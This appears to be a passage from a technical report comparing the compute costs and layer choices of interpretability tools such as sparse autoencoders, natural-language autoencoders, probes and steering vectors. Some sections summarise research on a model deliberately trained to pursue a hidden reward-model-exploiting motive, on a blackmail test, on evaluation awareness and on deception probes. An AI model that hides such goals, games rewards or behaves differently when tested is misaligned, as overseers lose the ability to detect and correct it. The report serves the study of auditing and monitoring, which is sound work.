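Training happens in two stages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a warm start, because an unmodified copy of the model has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a token, and it writes nonsense when used as the verbaliser. They cut passages at random points and record the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then writes a summary of what a language model might be attending to at that point. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor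 learns the reverse. After this stage, the pair typically explains 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and each description is rewarded according to how well the reconstructor can recover the activation from it. A penalty discourages drift away from readable text. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. Each step therefore involves generating several long texts, one token at a time, and updating two language models, whereas an SAE needs only a few matrix multiplications per activation.

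For Gemma-3-27B, this second stage took a day and a half on two nodes of eight H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, and raised explained variation from 38% to 71%. This single layer took more compute than the Kimi K2 harvest, even without counting the warm start. Repeating the reinforcement learning at all 62 layers of the Gemma model would take about 36,000 GPU-hours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explained variation grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size multiplies the training time. They warn that the procedure may be prohibitively expensive for frontier models, although they did train NLAs for Claude Opus 4.6.

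One NLA may serve several checkpoints. The researchers usually train their NLAs from early snapshots of a Claude model, and the results appear to transfer to the pretrained model and to other fine-tuned versions. They did not study this transfer carefully, but if it is reliable, a lab with many checkpoints could save a great deal of compute by not training an NLA for each one.

Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute. The verbaliser is as large as the model under study and generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a transcript takes at least 500 times the compute of running the model over it once. Generating tokens is also slower than processing existing ones. In the made-up 70-billion-parameter model, explaining one activation takes about 7 × 10¹³ FLOPs. Computing a million-feature SAE's features for the same activation takes 2 × 10¹⁰, or about 3,500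 times less.

For a 10,000-token transcript, explaining a sample of 50 tokens instead of every token cuts the output from 5 million tokens to 25,000, but it can miss important content. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the sampled explanations mentioned the possibility of a test less often than the model's own writing did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this to sampling only 50 of several thousand tokens, which often missed the relevant passage.

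A lab that already knows what it wants to ask can use an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles from NLAs and found that a simpler starting point, which took less compute, often did about as well. However, the oracles confidently invented answers, and their scores changed by up to 10% depending on the wording of the question.

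### The runs side by side

A dash in the table marks a missing figure.

| Run | Layers covered | Tokens | Activations stored | Compute | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (Gemma 2) | All of 2B and 9B, three of 27B | 4–16 billion per SAE | 20 PiB | About 6.5 × 10²² FLOPs | 15% of Gemma 2 9B's |
| Llama Scope (Llama-3.1 8B) | All 32 | – | None kept | – | – |
| Gemma Scope 2 (Gemma 3) | All, in five model sizes | – | 110 PB | – | – |
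| Qwen-Scope (Qwen3 and Qwen3.5) | All, in seven models | – | – | – | – |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 SAEs | All of 1.7B and 4B, nine of 8B | Up to 9 billion | – | 14 H20 GPUs, time unknown | – |
| SAE on Qwen3-1.7B | One | 80 GB of text | – | 116 A100-hours | – |
| SAE on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | One | 80 GB of text | – | 352 A100-hours | – |
| DLM-Scope (four models) | Six per model | 150 million | – | One to six GPUs, time unknown | – |
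| Kimi K2 Thinking harvest | One | 3 billion | 33 TB | 480 GPU-hours, harvest only | About 0.006% |
| NLA for Gemma-3-27B | One | – | – | 576 H100-hours, second stage only | – |

GPU-hours can differ widely between similar runs. *Teach the Way It Thinks* trained two SAEs with the same text, software and ratio of features to dimensions, but the one on the slightly smaller model took three times as many GPU-hours, on eight GPUs instead of four. Likewise, *DLM-Scope* used one H100 for Llama-3 8B and six for LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model of the same size. Hardware and software can evidently change the compute bill several-fold, so a lab should time a short run on its own machines before it commits to a plan.

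### Lower precision and smaller dictionaries

Storing numbers with fewer bits can reduce the memory and time needed to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a post by the Goodfire researcher chanind-goodfire, compares eleven combinations of precision on one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B. For an SAE with 262,144 features, using 16 bits for the weights and 8 for the optimizer state (the running averages that training keeps for every weight) cut memory to 45% of the baseline and made each step 1.41 times as fast. Accuracy on 113 classification tasks barely changed.

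The damage appeared in a different test, on the first tokens of a sequence, which have unusually large activations and which chanind-goodfire had excluded from training. On these tokens, the low-precision SAE's reconstruction error was 23 times that of the full-precision one. Stochastic rounding, which rounds numbers up or down at random so that small changes aren't always lost, reduced this to about 2.1 times and made each step only 1.6% slower. The test shows that a good average score can hide a large error on unusual inputs, but not whether low precision harms features for rare dangerous topics, because these tokens are unusual in the size of their activations rather than in their meaning.

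Low precision can also change the trained tool without warning. Some SAEs, including those in Gemma Scope, learn a separate threshold for each feature. One such SAE had 17 active features per token when trained at full precision and 70 when trained with an 8-bit optimizer state and otherwise identical settings. In a single shorter run, keeping the optimizer state for the thresholds at full precision largely fixed this.

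chanind-goodfire fitted an SAE with about a million features onto one H100, together with Gemma-2-2B, by using 8-bit optimizer state and recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. At the measured speed, training on 500 million tokens would take about 27 hours. The run lasted only 200 steps, so the quality of a fully trained SAE of this kind is unknown.

Another approach is to learn fewer weights. An ordinary SAE learns one number per dimension of the stream for each feature's direction. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) fixes most of these numbers at zero in a random pattern and uses the same weights for the encoder and the decoder. On Qwen2.5-3B, this SAE learned 7 numbers per feature instead of 2,048, so its decoder needed 293 times fewer values. It kept 84% of the ordinary SAE's score on a measure of how well the language model predicts text when it runs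 on reconstructed activations.

This saves the most where GPU memory limits a dictionary's width. It saves little disk space, because the sixty dictionaries in the made-up example would fill only 2.4 terabytes at two bytes per weight, compared with 12 petabytes for the activations. A lab would also have to check which features it loses.

Training on less text is a third option, alongside replaying stored activations. Ghosh and colleagues, who found that features settle later than reconstruction does, also found that single features identified known concepts about as well in SAEs trained on 5 million activations as in those trained on 500 million. Results for removing unwanted knowledge from a model varied widely, however. In 79% of comparisons, a language model could describe features more accurately when the SAE was trained on a deliberately varied set of activations, but randomly chosen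 activations gave better reconstruction. In these experiments, the model being studied still generated the full set of activations, and the researchers discarded up to 99% of them. To reduce the compute spent on harvesting as well, a lab would have to run less text through the model.

### What the accounts leave out

Published compute figures mostly cover runs that worked. For Gemma Scope, the formula gives 6 × 10²² FLOPs for the released SAEs alone, against a published total of about 6.5 × 10²². Both numbers are rough, but the small difference suggests that the total includes little of the compute for the trial runs Lieberum and colleagues used to choose their training settings. Other teams mention failures without reporting how much compute they used. Before the researchers introduced the warm start, some NLA runs ended in garbled text even as reconstruction improved. McDougall and colleagues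 first tried to build multi-layer tools by joining single-layer SAEs, and found the same concepts repeated at different layers. In the low-precision experiments, all eleven settings at first hit the same limit on width because a bug was converting the largest block of data back to full precision.

These figures also omit the compute for labelling features. If a language model with 70 billion parameters processed 2,000 tokens of examples for each of Gemma Scope's 30 million features, it would process 60 billion tokens and use about 8 × 10²¹ FLOPs, an eighth of the compute for training the SAEs. This estimate covers only one sparsity setting for each dictionary and does not include checking the labels for accuracy. A lab could use far less compute by labelling only the features that respond to text from the risk domains it cares about.

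None of the accounts includes a figure for staff time. Lieberum and colleagues call their project a significant engineering challenge, and McDougall and colleagues describe theirs as a greater one. Goodfire's six-hour harvest depended on engineers who could rewrite part of an inference server, and Goodfire does not report how long the rewrite took. The NLA paper has twenty authors, who thank Anthropic's training, systems and security teams for support.

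## Evidence across layers: where useful features are found

Training a tool for every layer takes a lot of compute, so most labs will train tools for only a few. How much they lose depends on what they want the tools to do. Researchers have compared layers by how easily a probe can read a concept, how well an SAE reconstructs the activations, how strongly an intervention changes the model's behaviour, and whether an investigator can solve a task. These measures often favour different layers.

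### Reading a concept

Probes depend least on the choice of layer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares probes for three concepts at several depths in a LLaMA, a Qwen and a Gemma model. The scores are AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). From 3/8 of the way through the model onward, AUROC varied by at most 0.04 between layers for any given model and concept. The default layer, about 44% of the way through, scored within 0.006 of the best layer in every case.

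For probes like these, one middle layer can substitute for most other layers. An AUROC gap of 0.04 may still matter for a monitor that must keep false alarms very rare, because AUROC averages over all thresholds.

The last layer is often a poor place to look for useful features. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) used each layer's activations as summaries of texts and tested them on 32 tasks, including classification and clustering. The models included Pythia, Llama 3 and Mamba, which is not a transformer. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2 to 16 percentage points on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

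Skean and colleagues link this to how language models are trained. In the middle layers of models that predict the next token, the activations of a text's tokens become less spread out, which suggests that the model is discarding detail and keeping more abstract information. Four image models with other training objectives showed no such pattern, and their accuracy rose through to the last layer. A fifth image model, which predicts an image piece by piece, behaved like the language models. The middle layers may therefore not be the best ones to study in a model with a different training objective.

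Peaks in probe accuracy can be misleading when accuracy varies little across layers. In Dream-7B, a diffusion language model with 28 layers, accuracy levels off between layers 13 and 23. According to *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), this made it impossible to choose between those layers by probing alone.

### Rebuilding activations

SAE reconstruction also varied little between the three Llama-3.1 8B layers compared earlier. But in some models, explained variation is a poor guide to what the SAE has learned.

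The cause is massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions at certain tokens, often the first token of a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) covers the middle layers of ten models. A single direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variation in activations, so an SAE could score well by reconstructing that direction and little else.

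If the dominant direction accounts for a share w of the variation and the SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, the share of the remaining variation that the SAE misses is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported error. This factor is about 3 for Gemma-2-9B and about 890 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The Qwen SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction.

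Massive activations also distort the choice of features to study. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. In five models, 44 to 48 of the top 50 features had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. A lab that picked the top-ranked features for a monitor would mostly get features specific to one training run.

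The fix takes little compute. Delisle and Tan subtracted the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back to the output. In the affected models, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features then reappeared across seeds. The error outside the dominant direction fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models tested. For Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token is enough and cuts the direction's share of the variation from 97% to 3%, but it hardly helps with Qwen-2.5-7B.

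The distortion also depends on depth. In Pythia-1.4B, the dominant direction accounts for much less of the variation at the last layer, and the problem with feature rankings disappears there. Two layers can therefore have equal scores but very different errors, so a lab should compare layers only on the variation outside this direction.

### Changing what the model does

Steering means adding a direction to the residual stream while the model runs, to strengthen or weaken a concept. It tests whether the model uses that direction, which a probe cannot show. The best layers for steering vary much more than the flat probe curves suggest.

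*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared probing and steering in three models that handle text, sound and images, using emotions as the test concepts. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes trained on sound or images worked best on text at layer 27, the last layer. Steering towards joy at that layer raised a separate classifier's probability of joy in the output by 0.02, the same increase as steering in a random direction.

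Steering at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised the probability by 0.55. The paper's headline 26-fold gap compares this four-layer result with steering at a single layer. Steering at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27, but the test used only 30 prompts and the confidence interval just includes zero.

The best probing layer ranged from 0.29 to 1.00 in relative depth across the three models, while the best steering layer stayed between 0.48 and 0.74. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing steering layers from this middle-to-late band. Other studies found the best layers earlier or later than this. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that take in images and text, reports that steering worked better at earlier layers. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found that layers 22 to 24 of 26 were best for changing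 factual and word-completion answers in Gemma-2-2B.

*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports a wider search, covering every layer of 14 models, for the best layer at which to steer a model towards using analogies. The table gives the chosen layers, with their depths in brackets.

| Model | Pretrained version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 (0.08) | 9 (0.35) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5 (0.12) | 18 (0.43) |
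| Gemma-2-27B | 0 (0.00) | 16 (0.35) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 (0.47) | 11 (0.34) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 18 (0.64) | 18 (0.64) |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 29 (0.60) | 24 (0.50) |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 45 (0.70) | 25 (0.39) |

The best steering layers in the chat versions are at fairly similar relative depths, between 0.34 and 0.64. The very early layers chosen for the pretrained Gemma models probably mean little, because steering worked poorly in those models wherever the researchers applied it. But the best layer in Qwen-2.5-32B moved by 20 layers between the pretrained and chat versions, and steering worked reasonably well in both. A lab that chooses a steering layer before fine-tuning should check it again afterwards.

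The best layer also depends on the concept. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that different behaviours peaked at different layers of the same model. It warns that testing only one fixed layer can make a concept look impossible to steer even when another layer would work. The usual choice of the middle layer seems to work for refusal. Billa found that a single direction at the middle layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct separated requests almost perfectly and was effective for steering.

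### Why reading and steering come apart

A probe only has to find a direction that separates two sets of activations, and a residual stream with thousands of dimensions has many. The probe's accuracy doesn't depend on whether any later layer uses that direction. In Gemma-2-2B, Billa's trained probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect on the answers.

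Billa explains this through the model's last step, which multiplies the stream by a fixed matrix to give every candidate next token a score. Adding a direction to the stream changes these scores by roughly the product of that direction and the matrix. If that product does not favour the intended token, steering will not reliably produce it. This account fits late layers best, since a direction added earlier passes through many more layers before the output.

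Later layers can also undo the effect of steering. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at a single layer where probes worked well had an effect at that layer, but the effect faded within a few more layers and never reached the output. Steering across a range of layers did change the output.

Timing also matters because once attention has copied information to other tokens, changing the original token may have no effect. In *Line of Sight*, erasing the activations of all image tokens was catastrophic in the early layers but barely affected the coherence of the model's text after layer 12. By then, the model had apparently moved the information it needed elsewhere.

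The best layers for reading a feature are sometimes also the best for steering it. *Steering Without Breaking* compares two small diffusion language models with the same architecture but different training objectives. In one, probes peaked at layer 8, but steering worked best at layers 5 to 7. In the other, the best layers for probing and steering matched, and steering at layers 8 to 10 had more than twice the effect of steering at layers 5 to 7.

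A lab that only wants to detect a concept can choose its layer by probe accuracy, but a lab that wants to intervene has to test steering directly, or it may train an SAE at the wrong layer. The public SAE for Llama-3.3-70B covers layer 50, but *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports better results from steering at layer 33. The paper acknowledges that choosing the layer after seeing results could have introduced bias.

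### The motive that one layer missed

A layer can also contain useful information and still lack the piece an investigator needs. The clearest example comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a deliberately planted problem. The model had learned to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. (A reward model is a program that rates answers during training.)

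This motive showed up as dozens of separate quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The model had learned about them from invented documents describing a University of Oxford study of biases in reward models. Finding only the quirks would not explain why the model had them.

The researchers usually place their NLAs two-thirds of the way through the model. Explanations from that depth often mentioned specific quirks but never mentioned reward models. An NLA just before the midpoint did reveal the motive. Its explanations referred to reward-model bias and sometimes named the invented study, even when the prompt was general, such as a question about the model's hidden goal.

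The default layer therefore failed on the most important question, although its explanations would have looked informative to an auditor. The two layers were only a little more than a sixth of the model's depth apart.

The researchers chose the better layer because earlier work on the planted problem had found a feature for reward-model bias there and none in later layers. An auditor facing an unknown problem would not have this information. The case also involves a single model with an artificial motive, so it does not show that the midpoint is generally better than two-thirds.

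A smaller experiment points to the same conclusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited NLA explanations of a model planning a rhyme, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", and replaced the model's activation with one rebuilt from the edited text. This consistently changed the rhyme in Claude Haiku 3.5, where they used the layer in which earlier researchers had located the planning. It did not in Claude Opus 4.6, where they used their NLA's usual layer. They suggest a layer mismatch, imperfect reconstruction, and a plan spread over several tokens as possible reasons.

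### The depth of the global workspace

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, gives a more general reason to study the middle layers. It describes a set of representations that a model can put into words and use in multi-step reasoning. The researchers compare this set to the global workspace in neuroscience, a proposed mechanism by which the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once.

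The Jacobian lens finds representations in a model's activations. For each layer, it estimates how a small change in the activation would affect the model's present and future outputs, averaged over a thousand prompts. Applied to an activation, it gives a ranked list of words that the model is inclined to say. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, these lists become meaningful about 38% of the way through the layers. After about 92%, they mostly show the word the model is about to write.

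The researchers acknowledge that the lens may work badly in early layers, so they also ran a test that does not depend on it. They blended the input vectors for two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From a depth of about 0.38, it switched sharply from one country to the other. This is evidence of a real change at that depth, although the test covered only country names.

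In a 60-layer model, the same range would cover about 32 layers. That is a reasonable place to look for unspoken reasoning, but too broad to determine which layer to use. If Haiku 3.5 has a similar range, it includes both the NLA layer that revealed the motive and the one that did not. The workspace also accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations, so searching only there would miss most of what the model represents.

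### How much neighbouring layers repeat

Because layers only add to the residual stream, neighbouring layers should have much in common. In Sonnet 4.5, the layers fall into three groups based on how similar their lens directions are: roughly the first third of the model, a long middle section and a short final one. The boundaries may look sharper than they are, because the researchers sampled only 25 layers. Layers with similar directions may still have different concepts active, as the NLA case suggests.

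In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) measured how strongly each feature's direction feeds into every feature of the next layer's dictionary in eight small models. For ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 Large, the five strongest links carried 23% of the total weight, which is a large share for five features out of about 20,000 but far from a one-to-one match.

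The paper's own method, which trains the features at each layer to predict those at the next, raised the figure to 55%. Part of this gain is automatic, because the method trains for something close to what the test measures. The method tracked a feature for positive evaluations from layer 14 to layer 17, but other features split, merged or faded along the way.

Sparse-to-sparse maps make features easier to trace, but they do not save compute, since training them took about 1.5 times as long as training an SAE. Kaneko and colleagues also tried one shared encoder for all layers, which preserved the model's predictions worst of the eight methods they compared.

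A crosscoder does not reduce training compute either, unless it has fewer features than each of the SAEs it replaces. It needs separate encoder and decoder weights for every layer, so a dense crosscoder with m features over ℓ layers takes 12dmℓ FLOPs per token, the same as ℓ separate SAEs with m features each. It does reduce the number of features to label. Ten SAEs with a million features each have ten million features to label. A crosscoder with two million features over the same ten layers would have a fifth as many to label but take twice the compute to train.

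Combining layers does not reliably produce better features. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs that learn from a pair of layers with single-layer SAEs. They removed the concepts each SAE had identified and measured how far a probe's accuracy fell. Across four models and three datasets, the cross-layer SAE did clearly better in two cases and worse in three. In the other seven, removing either SAE's concepts had little effect.

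The simplest way to save compute is to skip layers. Narrow dictionaries tend to miss rare concepts, so using wider dictionaries on a few well-spaced layers is a reasonable compromise, provided the lab first checks what those layers contain.

### A cheap test before training dictionaries

A lab can compare all its layers for a tiny fraction of the cost of one dictionary.

1. **Probe every layer.** *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a probe that needs no iterative training. Its direction is the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. The researchers averaged each text's activations over its tokens, tested the probe at all 32 layers by cross-validation, and chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. They used only training data for this choice, so it could not bias the final test.
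2. **Measure the dominant direction.** If one direction accounts for nearly all the variation at a layer, the lab should remove it before training an SAE there.
3. **Shortlist layers for steering.** Robertson and colleagues compare activations at the end of paired prompts that do and do not call for a behaviour. They rank layers by how consistently the differences point the same way. Searching only the top 15 layers cut the number of steering trials needed to get within 5% of the best result by 39.8% on average.
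4. **Confirm the shortlist.** A few steering trials, with random directions of the same size for comparison, show whether the model actually uses the direction.

For the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model, the first step might use 2,000 labelled texts of 500 tokens each. Running the model on them takes 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, about 1/19,000 of the compute needed to harvest activations and train a single dictionary with a million features. The averaged activations from all sixty layers take up only 2.4 gigabytes.

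For concepts that the model expresses in a single token, Billa offers an even simpler test. It applies the model's final scoring step to each layer's activations and checks how often the correct answer scores highest. This adds about 10% to a forward pass and takes roughly one-thirtieth of the compute of a brute-force search over a 32-layer model. For four of five groups of questions, the test chose a layer with at least 99.7% of the best steering effect. For the fifth, geography, it chose a layer three away from the best one, where steering had almost no effect. Two of the successes relied on directions computed from only three or four target prompts. The test also requires a single correct token, which a concept such as deception doesn't have.

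The point where the analogy direction stops changing much between layers is an unreliable shortcut for finding the best steering layers. *From Geometry to Behavior* describes the best layers as close to that point, but by its own figures they were within three layers of it in only three of the 14 models, and more than ten layers away in five.

Any of these tests could have missed the NLA failure, because they all require the lab to name the concept in advance. The Jacobian lens is more useful for open questions. On a model trained to exploit reward-model biases, the lens's output included the words "reward" and "bias". Computing the lens directly takes one backward pass per dimension of the stream for each prompt. If the thousand prompts averaged 200 tokens, this would take about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs for the made-up model, roughly a tenth of the compute for one dictionary and its harvest, and would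 cover all sixty layers. A lab could read the results on a few suspicious transcripts, then place its first NLA or dictionary where the words seem to explain the behaviour as well as describe it. If the lab has enough compute for a second, placing it at a layer far from the first would give some protection against a wrong choice.

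## Evidence across model sizes: when a small model can stand in for a large one

A lab that trains models in several sizes can study a small one thoroughly or spread the same compute thinly over a frontier model, one of its most capable. How much compute the lab saves by using the small model depends on the tool. Running a model with 1 billion parameters takes a seventieth of the compute of running the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model, and the compute for steering trials, NLAs and collecting activations for probes falls by roughly the same factor. The saving is smaller for dictionaries, because the compute for training an SAE grows with the number of dimensions in the residual stream, which differs much less between models.

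Suppose the small model has 16 layers and 2,000 dimensions. Training million-feature dictionaries for all 16 layers on 10 billion tokens would take 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about 1.5 times the compute for a single layer of the large model. Studying the small model instead is worthwhile only if the findings carry over to the large one.

### Larger models need wider dictionaries

The main evidence on how dictionary size grows with model size is still a comparison by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who found that larger models needed more features to reach the same reconstruction loss. The models shared GPT-4's design and ranged from about a millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute up to GPT-4 itself.

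The test used dictionaries with roughly 10,000 to 100,000 features, far fewer than the 16 million in the SAE from the same project. If large models have more concepts active at once, the fixed cap of 32 active features per token would also explain part of the gap. The result shows the direction of the trend, but not how many features a model ten times larger needs.

*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-2 small with GPT-2 medium and suggests that larger models use most of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific concepts. The researchers had a language model rewrite sentences to change their meaning but keep their structure. They classed features that stayed active through the rewriting as structural and the rest as semantic. Structural features carried over fairly consistently from the small model to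 the larger one, while semantic features tended to carry over either well or hardly at all. If larger models do use their extra dimensions this way, a small model's dictionary is most likely to lack the specialised concepts that matter for risks such as biological misuse.

### Carrying dictionaries and probes over

Chen and colleagues moved features between models with a stitch, a linear map that turns one model's activations into an estimate of the other's. They trained a map in each direction on ordinary text. Because the maps are linear, they can convert a whole dictionary at once.

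The converted dictionaries were poor. Moving from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B doubled the unexplained share of the variation from 21% to 42%, partly because a converted dictionary can use only as many dimensions as the small model has. But converted dictionaries were useful as a starting point for further training. An SAE on Pythia-160M trained this way reached about 90% explained variation with 30 to 50% fewer FLOPs than one trained from scratch, including the compute for the stitch. That saving applies when the lab already has the small model's dictionary and stored activations from both models, and nobody has shown that it holds for a frontier model.

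Probes carried over better. Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia-70M was about as accurate on the 160-million-parameter model as one trained on that model.

A newer method does without a learned map. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each text by its similarity to a fixed set of 300 to 600 anchor texts:

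1. Run the anchor texts through both models.
2. For each new text, join the activations from all layers into one long list.
3. Measure the angle between this list and the corresponding list for each anchor.
4. Train a probe on the angles from one model, then apply it unchanged to the angles from the other.

The number and order of the angles are the same for models of every size. The lab needs no labels from the new model and does not have to choose a layer. The table compares the AUROC of these probes with that of probes trained on the target model.

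| Task | Target model | Trained on target | Carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | Llama 70B, from Llama 1B | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Unsafe answers, BeaverTails prompts | Average of six models | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Unsafe answers, Toxic-chat prompts | Average of six models | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Will this maths solution be correct? | Average of four models | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Will this maths solution be correct? | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.79 | 0.52 |

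The Llama result is the strongest evidence for developing probes on a small model, but it covers only one task in one model family. Safety probes lost more performance when carried over, and the losses grew when Bakker and Louizos allowed only 10% false alarms. On BeaverTails prompts, carried-over probes scored between 0.58 and 0.79 on three models from families outside the original pool. Those scores are noisy because these models rarely gave unsafe answers.

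The GPT-OSS failure should worry a lab most. A probe trained on GPT-OSS could detect the information, so it was present in the model, but the carried-over probe did barely better than guessing. A lab could discover this failure only with labelled examples from GPT-OSS itself. GPT-OSS was the only mixture-of-experts model in that test, which may have contributed to the failure, and Kimi K2 is also a mixture-of-experts model.

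Researchers can also train one dictionary on several models at once, so that each feature needs only one label. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) did this for models that process images and captions, and raised a measure of agreement between the models' features from 0.22 to 0.80. The method forces every model to use the same features for the same input, so it builds in some of the agreement. The experiments did not compare language models of different sizes.

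### Carrying steering vectors over

Steering directions transfer less consistently between model sizes. Chen and colleagues transferred directions that control the language of a response between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The directions worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, and they tended to work better for common languages. Directions for following formatting instructions worked less well.

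*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Agarwal with all 20 ordered pairs of five models. Steering directions converted from one model to another had a win rate of 71.0%, compared with 68.0% for the target model's own directions. The difference was not statistically significant, and a baseline reached 65.7%, so the test provides little evidence about how well steering transfers between models.

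Some traits do not transfer between model sizes. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) studies how a student model picks up a teacher model's preference from unrelated data, in this case a preference for cats from lists of numbers. When both were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, the rate at which the student showed the preference rose from 2% to 68%. In students of four other sizes from the same family, the change was between -3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. Developers pretrain each size separately, so tests on a small model can miss a problem that depends on the large model's particular weights.

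### Are larger models harder to interpret?

Researchers disagree about whether larger models are harder to interpret, partly because they measure different things. One argument that they are harder is that they have more concepts and components. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention research, argues that components can combine in many more ways in models with 70 billion or more parameters, and that each output may depend on more of them. It also suggests, as a hypothesis, that superposition gets worse with size. Large models also reason at length and work as agents over many steps. Even a complete account of a small model that cannot do these things would not explain how a large one does them.

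Most of the evidence against using a small model in place of a large one comes from probes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false. Across nine models, every type of probe scored far lower on the smallest model of each family. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes detect evaluation awareness more strongly in larger models, with a power-law trend in four families.

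A larger model may get higher probe scores simply because it has a firmer grasp of the concept, not because it is better organised inside. *Caught in the Act* (2025), a study of deception probes, asked models to write deceptive arguments. A classifier judged 66.5% of the responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to be deceptive, compared with 79.2% from a 14-billion-parameter one.

The same study has evidence for both sides. Its probes were more accurate on larger models. The researchers also repeatedly trained a probe and removed the direction it used. Accuracy dropped quickly in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, but in larger ones they found tens to hundreds of directions related to deception. Some increase is unsurprising, because larger models have more dimensions and so more room for redundant copies. A monitor needs only one good direction, but a lab that wants to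 remove deception or explain it fully has far more work to do in the large model.

Both sides can be right, because a known concept often becomes easier to detect as models grow, while a complete dictionary of concepts becomes longer. This favours probing a frontier model for known risks over building a complete dictionary of its concepts.

Studies of steering disagree on how its effectiveness changes with model size. Billa found that the number of concept groups that passed a test for steerability rose from 5 of 23 in Pythia-160M to 9 of 23 in the 6.9-billion-parameter version, with little change above 2.8 billion. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that steering had less effect on refusal in larger models. Their fitted curve puts the peak effect at about 0.21 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.09 for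 13 billion and 0.08 for 70 billion. The curve has three constants and is based on only three models, so its close fit is little evidence that it describes the trend correctly.

Differences in measurement may explain much of this disagreement. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. With a common recipe that fixes the layer and the steering coefficient, steering seemed to grow steadily stronger with size across the Qwen3 family. But the same coefficient shifted the residual stream by 12% to 27% of its length, depending on the model. They then scaled each push to the length of the stream, and chose the layer and strength using separate concepts. Steering worked at every size, with no significant trend from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, although a moderate rise remains possible. Ali and colleagues also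 did not scale their pushes to the stream, so the decline they reported may be an artefact too.

### Guide Labs' scaling laws

The most direct claim that scale helps comes from Guide Labs, a company that sells models built to be interpretable. Its August 2026 post, *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws*, presents the results, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

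The company labels its training text with a library of over 33,000 concepts. A concept module sits between the model's last layer and its output, and splits each activation into labelled concepts, further concepts that the model discovers, and a remainder. The model and module train together. The researchers trained both next-token prediction models and diffusion models this way, over three orders of magnitude of compute, and measured four properties of the module.

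They first fitted each property m to training compute C alone, then to the number of parameters P and training tokens D separately:

m(C) = e ± A × C^(−β)

m(P, D) = e ± (A_P × P^(−α) + A_D × D^(−β))

Here e is the value the property approaches as models grow, and the sign depends on whether high or low values are better. The fitted constants differ between the two formulas. All four properties improved with compute. R², the share of the variation between checkpoints that a formula explains, ranged from 0.49 to 0.75 for compute alone and from 0.62 to 0.94 for the joint formula. Some of the increase in R² is automatic, because the joint formula has five constants instead of three and each model family supplied only about 16 to 24 checkpoints.

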